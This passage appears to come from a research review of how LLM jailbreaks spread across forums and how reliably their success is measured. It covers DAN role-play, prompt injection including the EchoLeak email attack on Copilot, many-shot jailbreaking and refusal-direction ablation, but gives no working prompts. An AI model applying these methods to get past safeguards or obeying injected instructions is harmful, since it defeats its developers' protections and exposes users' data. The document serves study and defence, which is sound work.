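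Twitter, now X, is a bigger gap. The researchers' only Twitter data came from an existing dataset, which contained 50 prompts extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, none of them jailbreaks. Yet one of Inie's interviewees said the active core of early jailbreakers was on Twitter. Some jailbreaks that seemed to start on Reddit or Discord could have come from a Twitter group chat. If people copied a prompt from the same chat to both platforms, the time between the two posts wouldn't measure how fast it spread from one platform to the other.

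A first copy is also weak evidence of how many people used a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues tried to estimate use more closely from votes. They recovered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat from February to December 2023 and tracked the votes for 76 jailbreaks. They dated each jailbreak from the day its net votes peaked, when it had gone "viral", and ignored the earlier period that Shen and colleagues' lags measure. They then simulated which jailbreaks people might have used each day, with half of the choices favouring the most popular prompts and half favouring those gaining votes fastest.

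In this data, different jailbreaks ranked at the top at different times, but the overall mix changed slowly. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine months. The slow change may partly come from how they built the data, because about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreak samples came from those 76 prompts, on a site that, according to Shen and colleagues, had stopped updating after May 2023. Users could still vote there, but the site had few new prompts, so its data can't show how fast people were inventing them elsewhere.

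### What PrompTrend adds

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used separate programs to check Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and specialist security forums every hour. The programs kept posts that matched a list of 127 terms, and a language model then classified each post as relevant or not. Between January and May 2025 the system produced 352 candidates, of which the researchers could read 312. Merging near-duplicates left 198.

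They tested these on nine commercial models, five from Anthropic's Claude family and four from OpenAI. All nine are now several generations old.

| Where the system found the item | Items | Success, all models | Success, Claude models | Success, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 (42.9%) | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 (31.3%) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 (18.2%) | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
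| Security forums | 15 (7.6%) | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

These success rates aren't comparable with the much higher rates, above 0.9, that Shen and colleagues recorded for the best prompts in 2023. Gasmi and colleagues tested each item as they found it, but also applied 71 kinds of rewriting, including translation, encoding and emotional appeals, and averaged all the results. Many of the rewrites may have weakened a prompt that worked in its original form, so 2.8% isn't the chance that a jailbreak copied from Discord would have worked.

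The scoring is also open to doubt. Models clearly refused in 52.9% of the tests and produced harmful content in 2.0%, while 44.9% of the answers fell in between. Counting a few more of those as successes would have raised the rates considerably. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report success rates of 11% for low-risk items and 17% for moderate-risk items, but they don't reconcile these with the overall 2%. They acknowledge that the differences between platforms are small.

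Discord's 42.9% share does not mean that nearly half of all jailbreaks start there. The paper describes these items as "first-seen" on Discord but does not analyse when each one appeared elsewhere. The share also depends on which servers, boards and repositories the researchers chose to watch. X was on their list, for example, but none of the 198 items in the results came from it. The study did not cover private channels or posts in other languages.

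The paper is also inconsistent about the route jailbreaks usually take. Its background section describes them as first discovered on Reddit, citing GitHub's home page. Its diagram, captioned as an "illustrative example", follows a hypothetical jailbreak from forums through GitHub, Discord and Twitter to Reddit. In its discussion section, jailbreaks start on Discord and then move to slower platforms. Gasmi and colleagues designed the system to track spread over time, but they published only a snapshot and left the tracking to future deployments.

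This matters for their most striking claim, that online communities often find weaknesses "weeks or months before" formal security assessments do. They didn't measure this themselves but cite Shen and colleagues, who measured lags between informal platforms, not between forums and formal assessments. The claim may still be true, but testing it requires comparing the dates of forum posts with those of papers and advisories, which neither study did.

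### What happened when Reddit closed a board

r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected its posts, and it supplied more than half of their Reddit jailbreaks. By December 2025 it had over 229,000. On 18 December the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned the board that morning, and that according to a user on X the members had received no warning.

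A notice on the banned board cited a violation of Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, but didn't specify what members had done. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that some prompts might have interfered with Reddit's deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI, but offers no evidence for it. A blog post, Robo Rhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, offers the opinion that Reddit meant to signal that open discussion of bypassing safeguards was no longer acceptable.

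Reddit closed the largest known board for jailbreaks, but r/ClaudeAIJailbreak remained busy. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026), a study of one family of role-play jailbreaks dated November 2026, eleven months after the ban, reports that the board had 37,000 weekly visitors and 148 weekly contributions. Reddit would presumably have closed similar boards too if it had wanted to end all such discussion. Something specific to the closed board may have led to the ban, but there is no public evidence of what it was.

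X changed its rules at almost the same time. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 16 December, announced new terms that would take effect on 15 January 2026. In the summary, X tells users they are responsible for their prompts and the resulting outputs, and mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services", but doesn't use the word "jailbreaking". PiunikaWeb reports that Pliny, the jailbreaker from the exchange about invisible text, had found the word in the full terms, which forbid jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Users who break this rule can lose their accounts.

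X's summary lists the change under interference with its services, so the rule seems to concern attacks on X's own products, such as the chatbot Grok, more than posts about other companies' models. Neither source covers how strictly X enforces it. PiunikaWeb wrote that the major platforms appeared to be coordinating, but the main evidence is that two announcements came within days of each other. The article also mentions GitHub removing repositories, without naming any.

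Nobody has published a count of where the members went. PiunikaWeb wrote on the day of the ban that Discord servers were filling up with Reddit users and some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it was too early to know who would stay. At least one site that uses the board's name runs on Lemmy, free software for Reddit-style discussion boards. Lemmy servers can exchange posts, and because anyone can run one, no single company can close them all.

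The Lemmy site appears to be small. urlert, a service that checks websites for threats, describes it as a place to share and discuss prompts for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. It labels the site as low-traffic and lists its rank as about 1.8 million on Tranco, which orders websites by popularity. The rank doesn't show how many members the site has, and people on other Lemmy servers can read its popular posts. Still, with a rank that low, it seems unlikely that a large part of the 229,000 people moved there. Many may have gone to Discord, joined other Reddit boards or stopped taking part.

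Some jailbreaks would not have needed to spread between platforms, because their authors posted them on several. Ackles and Whitson describe a jailbreaker who distributes the same work through Reddit, GitHub and a personal website. A ban on one board leaves the copies elsewhere up. Simultaneous posting also makes lags harder to measure, because a gap of a day or two between sites may only reflect the order in which the author uploaded the files.

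The ban did damage the public record, because a notice has replaced the board's threads, including the dated posts that could show when a jailbreak first appeared there. Researchers who want those posts need an archive made before the ban. If much of the discussion did move to Discord, newer posts will be harder to find, and the measured lags will be less reliable.

### What newer data could show

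As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Shen and colleagues' timing analysis with newer data. Much larger collections of jailbreaks exist, but they lack the details needed for this analysis. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on prompt security, introduced a database of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, over 300 times the size of Shen and colleagues' collection. Each entry contains the prompt, any system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), whether the prompt is a jailbreak, its tactic and a source label. The label can refer to an earlier dataset or an attack method, and entries don't record a date or account, so researchers can't use the database to trace how prompts moved between platforms.

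Creo and colleagues studied how conversations with chatbots changed over time. They used only one dataset, WildChat, for this analysis because most of the conversations they had collected were undated or came from short events. The complexity of what users typed stayed roughly constant, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so, which the researchers attribute to model updates. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when software rated both sides of it as toxic, a measure that does not show where the user found the prompt.

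The data for a newer study of Reddit exists. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how people reacted when AI companion services changed or broke down. It used the Arctic Shift archive to collect posts from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it, and compared the affected boards with three control boards. The same design could show whether activity on r/ClaudeAIJailbreak and similar boards jumped after the December 2025 ban, and whether the closed board's prompts reappeared there. It would need more than 14 days of posts from after the ban to tell a brief surge from a lasting move, and it would still miss anyone who had left for Discord.

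Collecting new posts may also be getting harder. In August, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit was restricting access for people who don't log in. Researchers who collect posts without an account could then miss more early copies of jailbreaks on Reddit, which would make the jailbreaks seem to arrive there later than they did.

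## Do forums find things before papers and vendor advisories?

Whether forums find something first depends mostly on what it is. Reddit users were sharing a famous role-play jailbreak about four months before researchers published tests of such prompts. The order is usually reversed for flaws in particular products, which the public hears about only after the company has fixed them. Laboratories have also discovered things that hobbyists picked up later.

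The first person to post publicly about a weakness isn't always the first to find it, since an earlier finder may have told only the developer. Prompt injection is a well-documented example.

### Prompt injection: a private report, a paper, then Twitter

On 3 May 2022, Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety start-up, found that a user's text could override the instructions a programmer had given GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company told OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. It later explained in *5 Years of Defending AI* that it kept the exact method private because the attack was so simple and effective. It also filed for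 patents on defences.

Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) gave the first public account in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, a paper submitted to a preprint server on 5 September, 125 days after the first report. They wrote 40 prompts in which a second instruction told the model to classify something wrongly. This worked 42.5% of the time on BERT, an older open model, and 67.5% on two of its relatives. For GPT-3 they showed a screenshot in which the model gave the false answer a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the true one. Nobody had yet coined the term "prompt injection", so it doesn't appear in the title or abstract, and a programmer building a product on GPT-3 would have had little reason to open the paper.

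Riley Goodside posted the attack on Twitter a week later. Accounts date the post to either 11 or 12 September, and both are right. The number in a tweet's address encodes the time of posting, and the address cited in Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives about 01:00 on 12 September in Universal Time, which was still the evening of 11 September in the United States. Simon Willison named the attack within a day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He also linked to Preamble's paper, which he had learned of from a commenter on Hacker News, so his blog's readers learned of the academic work through a forum.

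Public attention quickly produced new results. Goodside suggested a workaround on 12 September, and another user soon found a way past it. On 15 September, Twitter users took control of a bot that promoted remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried the attack before the bot shut down. Preamble then made its report public. Its statement dates the release to 22 September, 142 days after the discovery. However, Cefalu announced it as that day's news in a comment on the blog Schneier on Security late on 23 September.

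The May date comes from Preamble, which has a commercial interest in having been first. The server recorded the preprint's submission before Goodside's tweet, and Branch and colleagues mention in the preprint that they had reported the flaw to OpenAI. This is good evidence that Preamble found the flaw before it appeared on Twitter, but it can't confirm the May date.

Later accounts disagree about who discovered prompt injection. The Decoder wrote that Goodside "first became aware of the problem". Selvi credits Cefalu with the first report but writes that it stayed private until Goodside released it, which leaves out the preprint. In a note added to his blog on 13 October, Bruce Schneier linked to more details from "the researcher who discovered the problem". Anyone who relied on The Decoder alone would have concluded that prompt injection was discovered on social media.

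The early report didn't lead to a quick fix. In December 2022, seven months after Preamble's email, Selvi could recommend only partial defences, and there is still no general defence today. OpenAI does not appear to have issued an advisory about Preamble's report.

### DAN: from Reddit to the first papers

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character without ChatGPT's restrictions that users asked the chatbot to play. A college student named Walker posted the idea on r/ChatGPT in December 2022, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, of reading posts by people who were making "evil" versions of the chatbot and then testing the prompt for about an hour and a half. Users of the board therefore had the general idea before any of them used the name DAN.

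The exact date is less certain. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN* credits a different user with the first instructions, on 15 December. But that user's post was titled "The Human version of DAN", which suggests it adapted an earlier one. DAN existed by 15 December, 15 days after ChatGPT's release. Someone posted a revised version the next day, and the fifth version went viral after 4 February 2023.

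DAN and its close variants are the most widespread family in Shen and colleagues' collection. The earliest copy in the collection dates from 8 January, at least 24 days after the family first appeared. Missing earlier copies in this way can distort the measured lag between two platforms.

Some users found within days that the original prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company declined to comment to The Washington Post. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told the newspaper in December that ChatGPT was getting weekly updates, so a quick repair was possible. But users couldn't easily tell a repair from an unlucky attempt, and without a notice from OpenAI, any repair can't be dated reliably.

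Academics had started examining ChatGPT's prejudices and toxic answers by 30 January 2023, when *Exploring AI Ethics of ChatGPT* (2023) appeared. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an early test of forum-style jailbreaks, followed in April and was revised in November. It discusses DAN and cites a GitHub collection of DAN prompts. The researchers used jailbreaks of this kind to ask for the email addresses of people in the published archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.

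| Method | Correct answers for 88 Enron addresses | Correct answers for 100 addresses outside Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0 | 0 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 26 (30%) | 0 |
| The researchers' multi-step version | 37 (42%) | 0 |
| Multi-step version, majority vote of five answers | 52 (59%) | 0 |

Forum threads rarely contained a comparison like this one, in which the researchers asked for the same information with and without a jailbreak and checked the answers against the truth. Company addresses often follow a pattern, so a correct answer could have been a good guess rather than something the model had memorised. Still, the table shows that the role-play jailbreak made a difference, although it failed completely on the less common addresses.

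The researchers didn't present the basic idea as their own. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, by Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, likewise opens its survey of jailbreaks by noting that people without expertise had already jailbroken commercial models. In this case the knowledge clearly moved from Reddit into papers, often through GitHub, where researchers could find it.

### Many-shot jailbreaking: a laboratory's own discovery

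Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, together with a paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues. The method exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in a long prompt. A few examples had little effect, but the attack worked more often as the researchers added more, up to 256.

Early forum users could hardly have found this, because a typical model at the start of 2023 could take in only about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Even with later models, someone trying variations for an afternoon would probably have given up before the effect appeared. A laboratory can run thousands of trials and detect a steady rise in the success rate while the rate is still low.

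Anthropic shared the details in confidence with other AI companies and academics before publishing. It didn't say when it made the discovery or briefed them, so outsiders can't calculate how long the finding stayed private. The fix was still incomplete at publication, though one defence, which checked and changed prompts before they reached the model, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. These results are for models that are now several generations old.

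The idea had a public forerunner in October 2023, when Wei, Wang and Wang reported in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* that even a few examples could weaken refusals. Anthropic later showed what happened with far more examples. No earlier forum post describing the large-scale version is known, although one could exist on a private server.

### The refusal direction: a research forum ahead of its own paper

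On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers. The researchers found that suppressing one such pattern made chat models largely stop refusing requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Outsiders can do this to open-weight models, but not to ChatGPT or Claude.

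Some of the same researchers had described early experiments on one model in a LessWrong post in December 2023. The preprint came out on 17 June 2024, 51 days after the April post, with results for 13 open-weight models.

By May, hobbyists were uploading altered models to Hugging Face, and on 13 June, four days before the preprint, the machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne published a tutorial there. The forum post appeared before the paper in this case, but the same researchers wrote both. The gap therefore reflects how long it takes to finish a paper, and it isn't evidence that forum users found something researchers had missed. The wider community quickly turned the result into models that anyone could download.

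Altered models have since become common. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, analysed 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards, and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. The repository count doesn't show how much of this activity grew out of the 2024 post, because people also make such models by other methods, including further training, and several repositories may hold the same model in different file formats. Developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

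### EchoLeak and other flaws in products

EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could pass internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published advisory CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs released its account the same day. Reddy and Gujral published an academic case study, *EchoLeak*, in September. Forum users therefore heard about the flaw roughly five months after Microsoft did, and about a month after the fix.

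Other reports have gone less smoothly. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs Unpatched Data Exfiltration* describes a flaw in the page where developers read the logs of applications built on OpenAI's models. The security company reported it privately through Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounty programme, and followed up four times, but the report was closed as "Not applicable". PromptArmor then published an article, which reached fifth place on Hacker News. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after seeing the article and began working on a fix. It had not seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled it.

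*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes another report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, about ChatGPT exposing one user's data to another. Bugcrowd reopened the case before accepting it, and Uzonyi received $2,000. The title refers to a "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem", the difficulty of telling a real leak from personal details that the model has made up. A public forum would have faced the same difficulty with less evidence, since only the company can check whose data appeared.

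Private reporting also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn whether a flaw was fixed. In October 2025 the browser company Brave published flaws in AI-powered browsers after reporting them to the companies responsible. Willison noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether those companies had fixed the flaws.

Some documents don't fit neatly on either side of a comparison between forums and advisories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* looks much like a vendor advisory and rates the flaw "High", but Tenable is the security company whose researchers found the flaw, not the developer of ChatGPT. Developers also sometimes post information on social media that one might expect in an official document. The day after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote a long post on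 X about the risk of prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called it the most detailed account yet and complained that the launch post had said so little.

### The dates side by side

| Case | First known discovery | First wide public post | First paper | Developer's notice | Repair | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
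| Prompt injection | 3 May 2022, private | 12 September 2022 (Universal Time), Twitter | 5 September 2022 | None known | No general repair | Paper 125 days after discovery and 7 days before the tweet |
| DAN | By 15 December 2022, Reddit | The same post or an earlier one | April 2023, for tests of this kind of prompt | None known | Possibly partial within days, unconfirmed | Paper about 4 months after Reddit |
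| Many-shot jailbreaking | Before 2 April 2024, exact date unpublished | 2 April 2024, Anthropic's website | 2 April 2024 | 2 April 2024 | Partial at publication | No gap between post and paper |
| Refusal direction | By 27 April 2024, with early experiments in December 2023 | 27 April 2024, Alignment Forum | 17 June 2024 | None known | Impossible for downloaded copies | Paper 51 days after the post |
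| EchoLeak | January 2025, private | 11 June 2025, advisory and Aim Labs' account | September 2025 | 11 June 2025 | May 2025 | Notice about 5 months after the report, paper about 3 months later |

DAN is the only one of the five that ordinary forum users clearly found first. Persona tricks suit forums because anyone with a chat window and some patience can try one, and hundreds of others can try the next variation the same evening. Researchers run controlled tests of these tricks later.

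Work on a model's internals needs more specialised skills and more computing power, so researchers are likely to make these discoveries first. Forums then help to spread the results and make them easier to use. Product flaws can also take considerable skill to find, but the order depends mostly on the finder having a company to report to and often a reason to wait, such as a payment or an agreed publication date.

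Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't fit this division very well. Anyone with access to a chatbot that accepts long prompts could have tried it, and the laboratory's advantage was systematic measurement. Prompt injection doesn't fit well either. Preamble reported it as though it were a flaw in one product, but it affected every application that mixed a programmer's instructions with other people's text. OpenAI couldn't repair all of those applications, and the programmers who wrote them didn't know about the problem until Goodside and Willison publicised it.

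### Why public discoveries are easier to count

Five cases can illustrate these differences, but they can't show how often forums come first. All five became famous, and unlike discoveries made in dated public posts, private ones leave no public trace unless someone later talks about them.

The effect on a count can be large. Let *p* be the true share of discoveries that began in public, and *r* the share of private discoveries whose finders later reveal them. If researchers can see every public discovery but only the revealed private ones, the share that appears to have begun in public is

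*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

If half of all discoveries begin in public and one in five private finders later comes forward, the apparent public share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If forum users also independently rediscovered everything the silent finders kept to themselves, researchers would credit the forums with those discoveries too, and the apparent share would rise to 90%. Prompt injection would have been wrongly credited to the forums in this way if Preamble had never published its paper or its correspondence.

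Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *r*. The largest gap in the public record is probably developers' own tests, because a company that finds a jailbreak before release can train against it without telling anyone. What official records include also depends on policy. Microsoft began assigning CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services in June 2024, even when customers didn't need to act. Before then, a flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, might never have received one.

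Some forum discoveries are also missing from the record. Members of private Discord servers may have used a jailbreak for months before a researcher described it, and the threads that Reddit removed with r/ChatGPTJailbreak could have contained early versions of methods that now appear only in papers. These losses would make forums look slower than they are. For flaws in products, they are probably smaller than the losses from private testing, but for persona tricks it is hard to say which are larger.

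Gasmi and colleagues claim that online communities find weaknesses "weeks or months before" formal assessments. This is therefore true of DAN, at least when compared with published papers. It is not true of prompt injection, where the paper came a week before the tweet, or of EchoLeak, which the company fixed before any forum could discuss it.

A fairer test would start from a list that doesn't depend on where each discovery began. Researchers could take every prompt-injection flaw that received a CVE number in 2025, or every new jailbreak method in one conference's papers, and search dated forum archives for earlier descriptions. They could also draw a random sample of forum posts and look for earlier papers on the same methods. Both searches would need to match ideas as well as wording, and both would still miss discoveries kept in private chats or inside companies.

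## How accurate is what circulates?

An unedited screenshot of a jailbreak shows only that a model once produced some text. Readers can easily take it as proof that the method gives anyone correct and dangerous answers on demand, and they can misread the success rates in research papers the same way. Most of the evidence about exaggeration comes from researchers who re-tested published jailbreaks, because hardly anyone has tested the claims in forum posts.

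### One screenshot, five claims

Suppose a puzzle magazine runs a chatbot that must not solve the prize puzzle, which is a long sum. A reader finds that the chatbot will solve it while playing a sports commentator, and posts a screenshot of the answer. Another reader tries the method ten times. The chatbot gives an answer in eight of those tries, and two of the answers are correct.

| Claim | How to test it | Result for the puzzle |
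|---|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | Count the answers | 8 of 10 tries |
| The answer was correct | Compare it with the solution | 2 of 10 tries, or 2 of 8 answers |
| The answer would help someone do harm (here, cheat) | Ask what the person could do without it | Hardly at all, since a calculator gives the same answer |
| The method works again | Repeat it later and after updates | Unknown after that day |
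| The method works on other requests | Put different requests into it | Unknown, since the reader tried only one sum |

Suppose a jailbreak produces eight answers in ten tries, and two of them are correct. The poster can fairly report a success rate of 80% by counting every answer, and a stricter tester can fairly report 20% by counting only the correct ones. If each try has an independent one-in-five chance of a correct answer, the chance of at least one correct answer in *K* tries is 1 − 0.8^*K*, or 89% for ten tries. A poster who keeps trying will therefore nearly always get a good screenshot. Someone who doesn't already know the solution is worse off, because six of the eight answers are wrong and they can't tell which.

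### What a stricter judge finds

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known re-test of published jailbreaks, began with a failed attempt to reproduce one. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the start of what looked like dangerous instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

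They then built a test with 313 forbidden requests in six categories. An AI judge notes whether the model refused, and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An empty answer therefore scores as badly as a refusal. To check the judge, five people rated 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases, a method many papers had used, overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. The new judge overrated them by 0.01.

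When Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, most produced poor answers. On GPT-4o, only two scored above 0.5 on average. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models. Those models are now outdated, but the results still explain how most advertised jailbreaks can be weak while a persistent attacker succeeds.

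A high score doesn't show that a jailbreak makes users more capable, because the researchers chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. It also doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a convincing answer can be wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reported that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, answers the model had made up.

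In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more closely whether an answer gives an attacker what they need. Their judge splits each request into at most five weighted sub-questions and scores each separately, so a vague answer that recommends "appropriate" materials in an "appropriate" ratio gets little credit. When they re-tested five published attacks, one attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from over 93% to 69%. For every attack, at most a quarter of the successes were complete answers, and the rest were partial.

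Chu and colleagues reported that the judge agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 answers. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, re-tested it on the same answers with a different underlying model and measured 92.3% agreement, still the best of the six judges compared. The change of model may account for the difference. Mu also used a set of 330 answers from *JailMeter* in which the model had not refused. Human labellers counted only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The set concentrates on ambiguous cases, so this isn't a general rate, but it shows that the absence of a refusal can be weak evidence of a successful jailbreak.

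The judges can fail badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. Human labellers agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper's text gives 78% as the harmful share, but its counts show that the two percentages were swapped.) The labellers used a fairly lenient standard, counting an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice.

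This contradicts the near-zero bias reported in 2024 less directly than it seems to. Souly's team averaged the judge's errors over all kinds of answers, whereas the later set contains only answers the judge had accepted. Some of the attacks also made thousands of attempts per request, which collects the judge's mistakes along with any real successes.

One remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "successes" that people confirm. If a paper reports 60% and people confirm half of a sample of those successes, the corrected rate is 30%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends making this correction and reporting how many real successes the judge missed. The second figure matters because multiplying by precision removes false successes but doesn't add back the missed ones.

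In October, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. For translation into less common languages, such as Scots Gaelic, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attempts as successes, while a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. They read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the 96.0% figure is clearly wrong. The 2.7% figure may be too low, because they had not checked the stricter judge against human labels.

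In another experiment, they sent Llama 2, a model from 2023, the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. By the stricter judge's ratings, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. A hobbyist who tries a hundred wordings and posts the one that worked may therefore have succeeded by luck rather than because of the wording. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

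### The jailbreak tax

Researchers can't easily mark a dangerous answer as right or wrong, since that takes expert knowledge and nobody wants to publish the solutions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to sound sinister, replacing apples with bombs, so that the model's own training caused the refusals. They also reworded the problems with unicorns to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing the errors.

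They defined the tax as the fraction of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*.

*B* is the accuracy of the model without the added refusals, and *J* is the share of the jailbroken model's answers that are correct. If the magazine's chatbot would normally get the sum right 90% of the time, the commentator trick has a tax of (0.9 − 0.25) / 0.9, or 72%.

The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, varied widely across eight jailbreaks. Methods in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking reduced it little. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting methods drew answers in over 99% of cases, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one case, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail and concluded that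 one smuggler earned 7 kilograms more than another. The right answer was 20 kilograms, but a screenshot of the reply would have looked like a complete success.

Nikolić and colleagues did not find a lower jailbreak tax on larger models, but a later Anthropic study of Claude models did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty submissions and expert red-teamers, and one came from a post by Pliny on X. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Jailbroken Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack.

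The choice of jailbreaks may explain the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 hid the request in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. A more capable model can decode the cipher, but it can't recover details lost when another AI rewrites the question.

Multiple-choice questions are also easier than most real work. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, Zhu and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and if the trend has continued, jailbreaks reduce their performance on simple questions even less. It is no longer reasonable to assume, as it often was in 2023, that the answer in a jailbreak post is probably wrong.

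### Invented leaks and expired prompts

Forum users also share what they say are leaked system prompts. A model asked for its system prompt may repeat it accurately, but it may also invent a plausible one. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested this with prompts the researchers already knew. GPT-4 reproduced one of them completely. In another case, the model misinterpreted the request and replied that it had no text to analyse, and its reply contained only 22% of the true prompt.

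Outside such an experiment, people need an official text to check a leaked system prompt against. *Just Ask* (2026) compared its extracted version of Grok's system prompt with the one xAI had published on GitHub. The extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, which is high but still leaves room for an invented or missing rule. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the system prompts of its chat products, which apparently leaves xAI out. Even counting xAI, most supposed leaks have no public original to compare them with.

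When an alleged system prompt for GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Hacker News users questioned whether it was genuine, whether others could reproduce it and whether it might be a decoy, according to TechBriefly's *GPT 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025). Doubts don't necessarily slow the spread of a leak. In July 2026, a GitHub repository with a supposed system prompt for Claude Fable 5 gained 330 stars in three days, although the newsletter Enterprise DNA could not tell whether the text was real. The repository's owner had also tidied up the text for use with other models, so it was not an exact copy even if the original was genuine. Many of the people who starred it may simply have wanted a good template.

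People who collect leaked system prompts usually check them by repeating the extraction and comparing the results, or by asking the model about a passage that isn't in the supposed prompt. These checks catch many cases where the model makes up different text each time. They work less well when the made-up text stays the same, since a model could give everyone the same false text if it had learned it from an earlier leak.

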